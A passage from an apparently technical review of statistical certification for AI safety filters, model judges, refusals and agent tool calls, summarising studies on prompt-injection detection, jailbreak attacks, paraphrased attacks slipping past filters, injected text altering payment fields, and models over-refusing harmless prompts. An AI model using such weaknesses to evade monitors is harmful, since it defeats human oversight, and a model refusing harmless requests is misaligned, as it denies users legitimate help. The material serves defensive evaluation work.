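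Smaller groups answer the easy questions first, so the questions that reach a larger group are harder than average. Salem and colleagues therefore calibrate each larger group only on the questions that the smaller groups left unanswered. One variant uses separate calibration data for each level of the tree. A second variant, used in the main experiments, reuses the same data at every level. This lets the system answer more questions, but the guarantee has an extra error term and depends on an assumption about the scores.

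On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, with a 10% error target and δ = 5%, Qwen3-4B answered 84.9% of questions with a single threshold and 47.8% with the tree. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell from 69.5% to 47.5%. With a single threshold, the error on the test half exceeded 10% in 11% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 9% for Llama-3.1-8B. With the tree, it exceeded 10% in none of 500 trials.

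The groups in this experiment were bands of the model's confidence score, so the result does not show that the method limits errors for particular subjects or kinds of user. On MMLU-Pro, which is divided into subjects, the models answered almost no questions at the same target.

The theory also has a gap, because the method picks the loosest of 100 thresholds that passes at each group's share of δ without correcting for the search. The routing gate in an earlier section had the same fault, and using separate data for each level does not fix it. Salem and colleagues attribute the 11% figure to the looseness of the Clopper–Pearson bound in small samples, but the bound is just as reliable in small samples, only wider. The uncorrected search and random variation in the test questions are more plausible causes.

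Even with a corrected search, moving up the tree would weaken the protection of small groups. Suppose the classifier answers 1,000 leftover prompts under the top group's certificate and makes 80 errors, within a 10% target. If 50 of those prompts are in a rare language and the classifier gets 20 of them wrong, the error rate for that language is 40%, even though the top group's certificate still holds. An operator who wants a bound for the rare language has to make the classifier abstain on that language whenever it has no certificate of its own.

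A useful guarantee may be unavailable when there are too few labels. When Salem and colleagues calibrated Llama on ARC questions, it answered none of them with 25 labels, 28% with 50 and 70% with 500. With one group, a 10% target error rate and δ = 5%, the exact test needs at least 29 answers with no errors. With the five groups of their tree, each group needs 44, so a group of 30, the minimum size in their experiments, cannot pass even if every answer is correct.

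### Why each individual input cannot have a guarantee

Without assumptions about the distribution, no useful method can subdivide prompts so finely that each one gets its own guarantee.

Suppose a prompt x is too rare to appear in the calibration set, and the filter passes it with probability above α, averaged over calibration sets. If x were harmful and everything else stayed the same, the calibration set would not change, so the filter would still pass x with probability above α, and every pass would be an error. A filter that keeps the error rate on x at or below α whether or not x is harmful can therefore pass x at most a fraction α of the time. By the same argument, it can block x at most a fraction α of the time. With α = 5%, it must send x to review at least 90% of the time, whatever x contains.

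Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) distinguishes several such conditional guarantees and notes that the exact version for each input usually cannot be achieved. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates the formal result and credits it to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. When the prediction is a number, a method with a guarantee for each input must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input whose individual probability is zero. Estimating the probability of harm for one prompt instead does not avoid the problem, since *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the average outcome at a single input.

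Barber and colleagues then study a weaker demand, a guarantee for every group that makes up at least a share s of the population. A crude way to meet it is to limit the overall error rate to αs, where α is the limit for each group. For example, if a group with 10% of the traffic had an error rate above 5%, its errors alone would exceed 0.5% of all cases, so an overall limit of 0.5% is enough. Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better, because a developer who has to protect every possible group must allow for all the errors falling in one of them. For joint error with δ = 5%, lowering the target from 5% to 0.5% raises the number of error-free calibration cases needed from 59 to 598.

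The usual compromise is a guarantee for each group on a list fixed in advance. Barber and colleagues also allow other restricted families, such as all sets of inputs within some distance of a point, and show that how useful the guarantee can be depends on how complex the family is. The true label can also define the groups, as in certificates for the miss rate and the false-block rate, where the two groups are harmful and benign prompts. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a more general form, in which a developer chooses weighting functions and the errors must balance out under each one. Cherian and colleagues use this form in their claim filter.

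They also let the guaranteed reliability vary between prompts. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee that the answer contained no false claim would have required removing nearly the whole answer. Their method kept almost all of it with a 63% guarantee. That may be useful to a reader who sees the number, but less so to a safety filter that has to pass or block a prompt, because a 63% guarantee is rarely enough to act on.

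### Zero error under a stronger assumption

El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 work on noise-free selective classification shows that stronger assumptions can give a stronger guarantee. They assume that the true labelling rule belongs to a family of rules known in advance and that the labels contain no noise. The classifier keeps every rule in the family that fits all the labelled examples and answers only when these rules agree. The true rule is among them, so every answer is right, and the guarantee needs neither α nor δ.

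For a filter with a harm score, the family could be all rules that label prompts below a single cut-off benign and those above it harmful. If the highest-scoring benign example has a score of 0.31 and the lowest-scoring harmful one has 0.48, the true cut-off lies between them. The filter passes everything up to 0.31, blocks everything from 0.48 upwards, and abstains in between.

The rank argument limits how often the filter abstains. A new prompt can fall in the gap only if it is the highest-scoring benign prompt or the lowest-scoring harmful prompt of all n + 1. If the prompts are exchangeable and have different scores, the probability of this is at most 2/(n + 1). With 99 labelled prompts, the filter therefore answers at least 98% of new prompts on average and is never wrong. Without the assumption that every harmful prompt scores above every benign one, 99 answers with no error show only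 that the error rate on answered prompts is below about 3%, at 95% confidence.

The assumption is hard to defend for harmful content, since annotators disagree and no score ranks every harmful prompt above every benign one. It fails for the ten prompts at the start. Prompt 4 is harmful and scores 0.14, below benign prompt 5 with a score of 0.31, so no cut-off classifies both correctly.

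## How would a safety filter be certified?

A developer certifies a filter by applying an exact bound to labelled traffic. Most of the work is ensuring that the labelled cases meet the conditions of the proof. The table lists the steps for certifying a harmful-content filter and the condition each step is meant to satisfy.

| Step | What the developer does | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define | Writes down what counts as harmful, and whether the unit is a prompt, a reply or a conversation | A fixed meaning for the labels and the error rate |
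| 2. Sample | Draws units at random from the traffic that the certificate should cover | Exchangeability with future cases |
| 3. Label | Has people apply the definition without seeing the filter's scores | Correct labels |
| 4. Freeze | Fixes the model, its instructions and any preprocessing before using the labels | Equal treatment of calibration cases and new ones |
| 5. Choose thresholds | Tests a grid fixed in advance, with an exact bound and a correction for the search | A failure probability of at most δ |
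| 6. Report | Publishes the counts, α, δ, thresholds, answered share and sampling dates | A claim no wider than the test |

Under step 2, calibration cases can't come from a benchmark unless the claim concerns only that benchmark. Step 4 covers more than the model's weights, so a new system prompt, a different input-length limit or a provider's update to a hosted model creates a new filter that needs its own certificate.

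### Prompts, replies and conversations

A filter's error rate depends on whether errors are counted per prompt or per conversation. If a harmful conversation contains ten harmful prompts, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, at least one passes in 9.6% of such conversations. If an ordinary conversation contains 20 prompts, a false-block rate of 0.1% per prompt interrupts 2% of conversations. A developer who cares whether a conversation contains even one successful attack or wrongful block should therefore measure error rates per conversation.

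A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so its replies add another source of chance. If a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an unsafe reply, a user who sends it once will probably not see one, but if 10,000 users each send it once, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many replies a model can generate before the first unsafe one. For each prompt, their method gives a number L, and for most prompts the first unsafe reply should come no earlier than reply L. Waiting for an unsafe reply to every calibration prompt could take far too many generations. They therefore borrow from survival analysis, which estimates lifetimes from studies that end while some patients are still alive. Their method tests each calibration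 prompt with a known probability and gives each tested prompt a weight of one over that probability, so that it also stands for similar prompts that went untested. If no weight exceeds γ and there are n calibration prompts, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(first unsafe reply comes at L or later) ≥ 1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / n).

In the main experiment, the small language model Llama 3.2 1B completed sentences from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. The experiment used α = 10%, γ = 2 and about 19,900 calibration prompts. At δ = 5%, the square-root term is 4.4 percentage points, so the formal guarantee covers 85.6% of prompts. The measured share was close to 90%.

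Large values of L require many calibration replies. With γ = 2, L cannot exceed twice the average number of replies that the developer budgets per calibration prompt. To promise 10,000 replies for even one prompt, the developer in this experiment would have to budget about 100 million calibration replies in total.

The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts. Suppose a method assigned L = 1,000,000 to 10% of prompts and L = 1 to the rest. It would satisfy a 90% guarantee even if every large value were wrong, because L = 1 is always correct, as no unsafe reply can come before the first reply. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting prompts with high values and trusting those values at the same level.

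### A worked example

Suppose an operator wants to certify a prompt filter for a chatbot on a gaming platform, where about 2% of prompts are harmful. The targets are a miss rate of at most 1% and a false-block rate of at most 0.1%, both with 95% confidence. The operator freezes the filter and draws 50,000 prompts at random from four weeks of traffic. Annotators read each prompt with the conversation before it and label 1,000 harmful and 49,000 benign.

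The operator gives half of δ = 5% to each error rate and scans the passing thresholds from strict to loose.

| Pass if score is at most | Harmful prompts passed | Bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 of 1,000 | 0.37% |
| 0.10 | 1 of 1,000 | 0.56% |
| 0.15 | 3 of 1,000 | 0.87% |
| 0.20 | 7 of 1,000 | 1.44% |

The scan stops at 0.20, so the passing threshold is 0.15. A second scan sets the blocking threshold at 0.90, where the filter blocks 30 of the 49,000 benign prompts and the bound is 0.09%. About 4,000 of the 50,000 prompts score between the two thresholds, so the answered share is 92%.

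The operator can now claim, with 95% confidence, that the filter passes at most 1% of the prompts these annotators would mark as harmful and blocks at most 0.1% of those they would mark as benign. The claim holds for traffic like the traffic in the four weeks.

### Label error

The wording "that these annotators would mark" matters because the certificate bounds disagreement with the annotators' labels. Suppose a panel of experts reviewed all 50,000 prompts and found that 100 of those marked harmful were benign and 50 of those marked benign were harmful. The annotators would have been right 99.7% of the time, but the two certified bounds might not hold if errors were measured against the experts' labels.

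The 50 overlooked prompts bring the harmful total to 950. If the filter passes all 50, they alone make the miss rate 5.3%. In general, if a is the fraction of truly harmful prompts that annotators mark as benign, and m is the certified miss rate, then

true miss rate ≤ a + m × (share marked harmful / share truly harmful).

Here the right side is 5.3% + 0.87% × 1,000/950, or 6.2%. The worst case is plausible if the filter was trained on labels from the same annotators, since it may miss the same kinds of harm they do.

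A filter that is better than its annotators can fail the test because of its correct blocks. If it recognised and blocked all 50 overlooked prompts, the test would count them as 50 false blocks, but a target of 0.1% allows only 35.

The 100 benign prompts marked as harmful cause a similar problem. The 1% target allows only three passes among the 1,000 prompts, so the filter must block or escalate at least 97 of the 100. The problem gets worse when harmful prompts are rarer. If 0.1% of prompts are harmful and annotators wrongly mark 0.5% of benign prompts as harmful, about five in six harmful labels are wrong.

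For selective error, the correction is simpler. A verdict that is wrong must either disagree with the label or agree with a wrong label, so

true selective error ≤ certified selective error + label error among answered cases.

Reviewing every prompt marked harmful a second time takes little work, since there are only 1,000. Finding harmful prompts among those marked benign takes much more, because the filter passed about 45,000 of them in the example. To show that overlooked harm adds at most one percentage point to the miss rate, experts would have to review about 14,200 of these passed prompts, chosen at random, and find none harmful. The review has its own failure probability, which the operator must add to δ.

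A developer can also define harm by procedure, for example as the majority vote of three annotators who follow a written policy. The labels are then correct by definition, but the claim covers only what such a vote would decide, and it no longer holds if the policy or the pool of annotators changes.

Using a model as the judge makes labels easy to obtain, but its errors carry over into the certificate in the same way. Davidov and colleagues, who had no human labels, call a reply unsafe when the toxicity model Detoxify scores it above 0.5. Their bound therefore concerns the first reply that Detoxify would flag.

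*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses one model as both the filter and the judge. After a language model writes each claim (roughly a sentence) of a reply, a guardrail model such as Llama Guard 3 estimates whether the text is safe. If its margin in favour of "safe" is too small, the system deletes the claim and generates another. The certified risk is the same guardrail's estimate of the probability that the finished reply is unsafe.

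Kang and colleagues ran their experiments on harmful requests with added text that an algorithm had optimised to defeat the language model. Every configuration tested against a 10% limit had a measured risk below 10%. The inequalities in the proof of their first theorem bound only the average risk, although the theorem appears to bound the risk of each reply. An average of 10% could mean that one reply in ten is certainly unsafe.

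The choice of judge is a bigger limitation. Kang and colleagues prove that, if one unsafe claim makes a whole reply unsafe, their basic method produces the same distribution of replies as generating whole replies until the guardrail accepts one. Suppose an attack makes 80% of replies harmful, and the guardrail accepts every benign reply and 5% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 replies, it accepts 200 benign ones and 40 harmful ones, so one in six accepted replies is harmful, although the guardrail rates all of them as safe.

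### Deferring to a guardian

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) links two models. A primary model scores the available options, for instance by helpfulness, and the system keeps every option within a margin λ of the best score. If only one remains, the system uses it. Otherwise the system abstains, and a more cautious guardian model chooses among them.

The loss is the difference between the guardian's highest score for any option and its highest score for an option that the primary model kept. A wider margin λ keeps more options, so it never increases the loss, and conformal risk control can therefore set λ so that the average loss is at most α. If the guardian gives a harmful option its highest score and the primary model keeps that option, the loss is zero, so the loss doesn't measure the guardian's own mistakes.

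Overman and Bayati tested this on 3,552 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with human labels for helpfulness and safety. In each pair, the more helpful reply was not the safer one. The guardian was a rule that picked the reply annotators had labeled less severe. Access to these labels made it an almost perfect judge, but a deployed system doesn't have them for new replies.

The loss in this test was the extra severity of the chosen reply, on a scale from 0 to 3. With 500 calibration pairs and a limit of 0.30, the loss averaged 0.245, compared with 0.676 for the primary model alone. The guardian made the choice in 72% of cases. The system chose the more helpful reply in 33% of cases, down from 52%. At a limit of 0.50, the loss averaged 0.482 with a standard deviation of 0.053. The average met the limit, but the loss probably exceeded it in more than a third of the splits.

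In 16% of the pairs, the annotators' severity labels also apparently contradict their judgement of which reply was safer. The pairs were selected so that the more helpful reply was not the one judged safer, but in these cases it was labelled less severe. A certificate based on one kind of safety label would not carry over to the other.

### Dependent cases

The exact bounds assume that the calibration cases are independent tests. Suppose a developer writes 60 attacks, has a language model rephrase each one four times, and finds that the filter misses none of the 300 prompts. The Clopper–Pearson bound on the miss rate at δ = 5% is then 1.0%. If the filter always treats the five versions of an attack alike, the developer has run only 60 independent tests, and the bound should be 4.9%.

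When the versions are only partly alike, a common approximation for the effective number of cases is

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. With k = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 prompts are worth about 100, and the bound is about 3%.

Prompts from one conversation are a group of this kind, because they share a user, a topic and often wording. A developer who samples whole conversations can treat each harmful conversation as one case and count an error if any harmful prompt in it passes. The binomial bound then applies, with the number of these conversations as the sample size. The developer can instead compute the fraction of harmful prompts that pass in each conversation and apply the betting bound, which allows losses between 0 and 1. This bounds the average of that fraction over conversations, so a conversation with two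 harmful prompts counts as much as one with fifty.

Duplicates can stay in a random sample of traffic. If one popular jailbreak makes up 30% of harmful prompts, it should make up about 30% of the harmful calibration prompts, and deleting the copies would give it too little weight. The draws remain independent as long as the developer picks each prompt separately from the same large pool.

Error guarantees from a random sample of prompts are harder to justify beyond the pool the sample came from. Suppose 40 accounts sent most of the harmful prompts in March. A random sample from March supports a claim about March, but next month's attackers will be different people. For a claim about them, the independent unit is closer to the account than to the prompt, so a thousand harmful prompts may contain little more information than a few dozen independent ones.

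If a developer pools a benchmark and splits it at random, the filter may have trained on near-copies of its calibration prompts. The certificate is still valid for that benchmark, but it may not hold for new traffic, which may contain fewer prompts that resemble the training data. The developer can avoid this by freezing the filter and then drawing the calibration cases from traffic, so that any near-copies of training prompts appear about as often in calibration as they do in use.

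### Certifying a model judge by its instructions

Many filters give only a verdict, not a score, so they have no threshold to adjust. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) considers a general-purpose language model that reads a system prompt describing the policy and answers BLOCK or ALLOW. The method searches for a system prompt that makes the model allow as many benign inputs as possible, subject to a certified limit on the missed-attack rate. This rate is the miss rate of a filter that never abstains.

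The simpler method, CPS, generates 20 candidate system prompts from training data. It then tests each on separate attacks, using a Clopper–Pearson bound with a Bonferroni correction at δ = 10%, and picks the passing candidate that allows the most benign inputs.

If none of the 20 candidates is good enough, CPS returns nothing. The second method, CRISP, writes new candidates in response to earlier results. This would normally invalidate the certificate, since later candidates would depend on the attacks used to test them. CRISP limits this dependence by revealing very little about those attacks. It first computes a bound on the training attacks and rejects the candidate if that bound is above the target. Otherwise, it compares this bound with one from the certification attacks. If the training bound is higher, the search receives only that bound. If not, the search receives a rounded estimate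 and uses part of a limited budget, stopping when the budget runs out. The method divides δ among all the checks and possible answers.

The table shows test results on BIPIA, a set of documents, some containing hidden instructions. Each cell gives the share of attacks missed and the share of benign documents allowed.

| Judge | Target | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 6%, 84% | 2%, 58% |
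| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 12%, 86% | 11%, 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25%, 88% | 20%, 86% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | none certified | 1%, 78% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | none certified | 14%, 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 17%, 86% | 18%, 89% |

With the initial, unoptimised prompt, the judges missed 60% and 38% of the attacks. Across two sets of injection attacks, CPS found no prompt it could certify in four of twelve settings, while CRISP found one in all twelve. This is partly because the samples were small. The second set, Deepset, had only 149 attacks for certification, so a candidate prompt could meet the 10% target only if the judge missed at most five of them (3.4%).

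Jawad and colleagues also used the method to screen replies. At a 30% target, the CPS judge missed 21% of replies that leaked a confidential system prompt and 15% of those that disclosed sensitive information.

These targets are loose for a safety filter. BIPIA had 903 certification attacks, and a 1% target would have allowed CPS at most one miss among them.

Jawad and colleagues repeated the CRISP experiment with GPT-4o mini on 50 new splits of BIPIA. With a 20% target for the missed-attack rate, 49 splits produced a certificate, and all 49 met the target on test data. With a 30% target, all 50 did. The missed-attack rate averaged 9% and 15%, respectively. But every split came from one pool of 3,000 documents, so the experiment is weak evidence about other attacks. The researchers removed only exact duplicates. Another of their datasets includes attacks built from a few jailbreak templates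 and encodings, so those attacks are unlikely to be independent.

The judge in this study cannot abstain, but a developer could add that option with two prompts, one certified for a low miss rate and the other for a low false-block rate. The filter would pass an input if both prompts allow it, block it if both block it, and otherwise send it to a reviewer. It would pass a harmful input only if the first prompt allows it, so its miss rate cannot exceed the first prompt's. Likewise, its false-block rate cannot exceed the second prompt's.

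### Benchmark scores and unlabelled traffic

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) points out that developers usually evaluate guardrails on labelled benchmarks. A benchmark score is an observed error rate with no allowance for chance, but the allowance is easy to compute. In tests by Jawad and colleagues, the PIGuard classifier missed 15% of 294 BIPIA attacks, which gives an upper bound of about 19% on its true miss rate at 95% confidence.

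Scores also depend on the benchmark. ProtectAI's injection classifier missed 88% of the attacks in BIPIA and 55% of those in Deepset, so neither figure would reliably predict its miss rate on attacks from a third source.

Some operators cannot label their own traffic because they have promised customers that nobody will read it. Faulkner and colleagues address this case with a second model that estimates how likely each of a guardrail's verdicts is to be correct. They train it on public datasets and test it on one it has not seen, rotating through 13 datasets. The operator can accept the verdicts with the highest estimates and abstain on the rest.

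The three guardrails studied were wrong on 33% to 44% of the pooled cases. When the system abstained often enough to lower the observed error to 15%, the best second models kept 37.5% to 52% of verdicts, while a perfect ranking could have kept 66% to 79%. At 10% observed error, the best second models kept 24% to 36%.

These measurements do not certify the error rates. The cut-offs come from the same test results as the error rates, though with more than 46,000 cases this matters less than the change of dataset. The second model's estimates were also unreliable as probabilities. On unseen datasets, even the best-calibrated model's confidence typically differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimates to rank verdicts, not to measure a guardrail's accuracy in use.

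The ranking could serve as the score in a certificate, but the operator would need labelled cases from the traffic itself. If only some customers let annotators read their prompts, the certificate covers traffic like theirs but not that of customers who refuse, whose conversations may well be more sensitive.

### Formal verification

Formal verification of a classifier proves a property for every input in a defined region. For example, a developer could try to prove that a filter that blocks a particular harmful prompt also blocks every version of it with up to two characters changed. A prompt of 100 characters has about 44 million such versions if each character can be any of 95 symbols. For larger regions, a verifier computes limits on the network's internal values instead of trying every input.

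Such a proof needs no random sample and has no failure probability. It also holds against an attacker who searches the region for a weak point, whereas a statistical certificate assumes that inputs arrive at random. A filter with a certified miss rate of 1% could still have a weak point near every prompt it blocks. But the proof covers only the chosen region around one prompt. A paraphrase that changes every word lies outside that region, and nobody has a precise mathematical description of all the ways to make the same harmful request.

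Jawad and colleagues showed that repeated attempts can get many attacks past a filter. They tried up to 100 altered versions of each of 30 BIPIA attacks, with changes such as misspellings, odd capitalisation and added harmless text. A prompt from an ordinary optimiser let through at least one version of 80% of the attacks, while the CRISP prompt with a 10% target let through at most 7%. With only 30 attacks, 7% is two successful attacks, and the 95% upper bound is about 20%. The search could also have missed versions that would have got through.

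A developer can combine the two approaches by drawing harmful prompts at random from traffic and counting an error whenever the verifier fails to prove that the filter stops every version of the prompt in the region. If the verifier succeeds on all prompts in a sample of 299, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of harmful prompts have a version in the region that the filter would pass.

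## Can refusals and agent actions be certified in the same way?

The exact bounds that certify a filter also work for a chatbot's refusals and an agent's actions if the developer counts the right errors over independent cases. Both conditions are harder to meet than they are for a filter, because refusals are easy to mistake for abstentions and the actions within one task depend on each other.

### Refusal and abstention

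A refusal is a verdict, and it is wrong if the request was harmless. An abstention leaves the verdict to a reviewer or another model. If a system abstains and then refuses by default, the user still gets a refusal, which counts as the whole system's verdict.

Counting refusals as abstentions changes the number of errors on XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and 200 unsafe ones. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a model trained to give fixed refusals refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts (23) and 76% of the unsafe ones (152). It complied with the other 48 unsafe prompts, so it made 71 errors in all. If the developer counted refusals as abstentions, the 23 false refusals would no longer be errors, leaving 48. A model that refused all 450 prompts would then have no errors, even though it refused 250 harmless ones.

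False refusals can be common in models with high safety scores. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless borderline ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836. The Qwen 3.5 models had safety scores of 98% to 99% but complied with only 78% to 84% of harmless borderline prompts.

A low refusal rate is ambiguous too. *RefusalBench* (2026), which studies refusals of biology research prompts, includes a control set of prompts that a model should refuse. Three models refused at most 1.3% of the control prompts, so their answering research questions doesn't show that they can distinguish research from misuse.

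A developer therefore needs two certificates, one for the share of harmless requests refused and one for the share of harmful requests answered. If the chatbot has no adjustable threshold, each certificate needs only one Clopper–Pearson bound. For the XSTest results above, the two upper limits at 95% confidence are about 13% and just under 30%. These limits apply only to prompts like those in XSTest.

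### Harmless prompts in other words

In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi examines how often five production classifiers (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) reject reworded harmless prompts. The audit started from 150 harmless "anchor" prompts. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of harmless paraphrases. The anchors came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, which collect harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the rates for ordinary traffic should be lower.

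The audit uses a permutation test, which is the rank argument with paraphrases of one prompt as the calibration set. Suppose a developer has 19 paraphrases of a harmless prompt and the classifier scores all 20 versions. If the versions are exchangeable, the original is equally likely to hold any rank. Its p-value is

p = (1 + number of paraphrases that score at least as high) / 20.

Over many prompts, the p-values should spread evenly over 1/20, 2/20 and so on up to 1. A rule that rejects a prompt only when p is at most 5% will reject at most 5% of harmless originals.

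Punjabi found that the p-values were far from uniform. The largest gap between their cumulative distribution and the uniform one ranged from 0.13 to 0.28 across classifiers. With 150 anchors, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above 0.11.

This result also casts doubt on the test's assumption that the originals and paraphrases are exchangeable. If they are, the p-values are evenly distributed for any classifier, however bad, unless scores are tied. Uneven p-values therefore suggest either many ties or a systematic difference between the originals and the paraphrases. Such a difference is plausible because a paraphrase may remove an alarming word, for example by replacing "kill" with "stop" in a question about how to kill a computer process.

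The proposed correction, Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration, gives each prompt its own threshold based on the scores of its paraphrases. It lowered the false-positive rate to 11–23%, but detection on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five classifiers detected only 10–14%, so they blocked attacks no more often than one would expect them to block harmless prompts. This would happen if an attack's threshold came from paraphrases of the same attack, which would also score high. Punjabi suggests using the correction as a diagnostic, because Llama Guard 4 still detected 42% and the others did not.

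Punjabi also proposes a split-conformal variant for deployment. Such a threshold limits false positives only on average over calibration sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes that with 100 calibration points and a nominal rate of 10%, the actual rate can exceed 15%, as it does for about one calibration set in eighteen. With 1,600 points, even a rate above 12% is very unlikely.

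Chatbots' own refusals can be just as sensitive to wording. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) measures this by matching each refused prompt with nearby paraphrases that the same model accepts. A certificate for the average false-refusal rate would not reveal such cases.

### Abstaining from doubtful answers

An early conformal method for making language models abstain dealt with wrong answers rather than harmful ones. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) generate several replies to a question and ask the model which ones agree. The reply with the most matches becomes the answer, and the number of matches is its score. If the score is below a threshold, the system replies "I don't know".

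Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that the joint error is at most α on average. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues look for the threshold that meets this limit with the fewest abstentions. The score can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

"I don't know" is a real abstention because it leaves the question open. If a developer applied the same method to a chatbot but used "I can't help with that" as the abstention, the method would count every refusal of a harmless request as a success.

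The paper also turns the average guarantee into one that holds with high probability. The developer splits the calibration set into ln(1/δ) parts, rounded up, computes a threshold from each and keeps the strictest. By Markov's inequality, each threshold has at most a 1/e chance of a true error above eα, where e is about 2.72. For δ = 5% there are three parts, and the chance that all three thresholds fail is at most 1/e³, or just under 5%. This method is simple, but certifying a joint error of 5% takes about 160 calibration cases even if the system makes no errors, whereas the exact binomial bound needs 59.

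### A judge that escalates

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) certifies a language model that judges which of two replies is better. It bounds the selective error, where an error is a disagreement with the majority of human annotators. It chooses the threshold by scanning from strict to loose with exact binomial bounds.

The judge's confidence score comes from simulated annotators. The prompt shows the model a few choices made by one human annotator, and the model predicts a preference for the new pair. The method repeats this with examples from other annotators and averages the predicted probabilities. For GPT-4 on one chatbot benchmark, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 to 10 percentage points.

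A cascade of judges lowers the cost. Mistral-7B judges each pair first. If it is uncertain, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5 is uncertain, the pair goes to GPT-4. If GPT-4 is also uncertain, the system gives no verdict. The table compares the cascade with GPT-4 at a threshold chosen by observed agreement alone. Each result comes from 1,000 random splits with 500 calibration pairs and δ = 10%.

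| Data | Required agreement | Method | Pairs judged | Splits that met the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | GPT-4, observed agreement | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Summaries | 90% | Cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot replies | 85% | GPT-4, observed agreement | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chatbot replies | 85% | Cascade | 63.2% | 91.0% |

On the chatbot replies, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts. Human annotators also disagreed more about the pairs that the cascade left undecided. Individual annotators agreed with the majority 82% of the time on those pairs, compared with 90% on the pairs it judged.

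The developer must calibrate each later judge on the pairs that all earlier judges abstained on, which are harder than average. If each judge's error rate on the pairs it decides is at most α, the cascade's error rate is too, because it is a weighted average of the judges' rates. But each judge's calibration can fail to ensure that bound with probability up to δ, and these probabilities add up. With three judges calibrated at δ = 10% each, the chance that at least one exceeds α could be as high as 30%.

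Jung and colleagues certify preferences between replies, but the same procedure could certify a judge that decides whether a refusal was justified. The certificate would cover the judge's agreement with human annotators, even where most of them are wrong.

### Tool calls

An agent acts by making tool calls, such as a payment with fields for the account and the amount. An attacker can hide text in an email or web page that changes one of these fields. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) assigns each field a role, such as "target" for a recipient or account, "credential" for a password, or "content" for the body of an email. Each role has its own threshold.

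The calibration unit is a single field. Its score s is higher if the field resembles untrusted text more than the user's request, and the system allows the field if s is at most a threshold τ. The loss is 1 if the system allows a field that untrusted text has changed against the user's wishes, and 0 otherwise. Conformal risk control then limits the average loss within each role.

A single limit for all fields can hide failures in a rare role, just as an overall limit for a filter can hide them in a small group of prompts. Target fields made up about 12% of fields in the tests, so an overall limit of 1% would allow errors in up to about 8% of them. On the InjecAgent benchmark, a system with one threshold allowed errors in 2.9% of all fields, well below its 10% limit, but it let through every attacked target field.

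The next table gives averages over six language models, based on replays of recorded tasks. The last two columns give the share of tasks completed when the system rejects a suspicious call and when it instead restores the suspicious field to a trusted value. PACT is a system that traces where each argument came from.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Completed, rejecting calls | Completed, restoring fields |
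|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| One threshold for the whole call | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% |
| Fixed rule modelled on PACT | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| One threshold per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

Separate role thresholds stopped every attack in the test, but rejecting suspicious calls cut task completion by almost three quarters. The comparison also favours the role thresholds on safety, because their limits were 1% or 2%, while the whole-call method's limit was 10%. Nobody reran the agents after an intervention, so the completion rates don't reflect any recovery or further mistakes.

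Credentials were too rare to certify separately. The six models' calibration sets each contained between 0 and 22 credential fields, and a 1% limit on average requires at least 99. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, so the certificate covers only the average over the pool.

The certified rate is a joint error, so it also depends on how common attacks are. In these tests, 85% to 94% of target fields were attacked. The developer can remove this dependence by calibrating only on attacked fields, which bounds the equivalent of a miss rate.

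### Phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses one threshold for all actions of an agent that operates a phone. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of each proposed tap, swipe or typed text. If the score is low enough, the phone executes the action. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to abort, ask the user to confirm or have the agent reconsider.

Each calibration example is one proposed action, and the loss is 1 if the action is harmful and the phone executes it. Conformal risk control therefore limits the joint error, which is the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. The text claims a stronger guarantee, that a 1% limit keeps the share of harmful actions among executed ones (the selective error) at 1% on average. BOKBO's theorem for robots had the same gap between joint and selective error.

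On a held-out set of 1,075 actions with a 5% limit, the agent executed 90% of actions, and 2.4% of all actions were both harmful and executed. The selective error, the share of executed actions that were harmful, was therefore about 2.7%, so both measures were within the limit.

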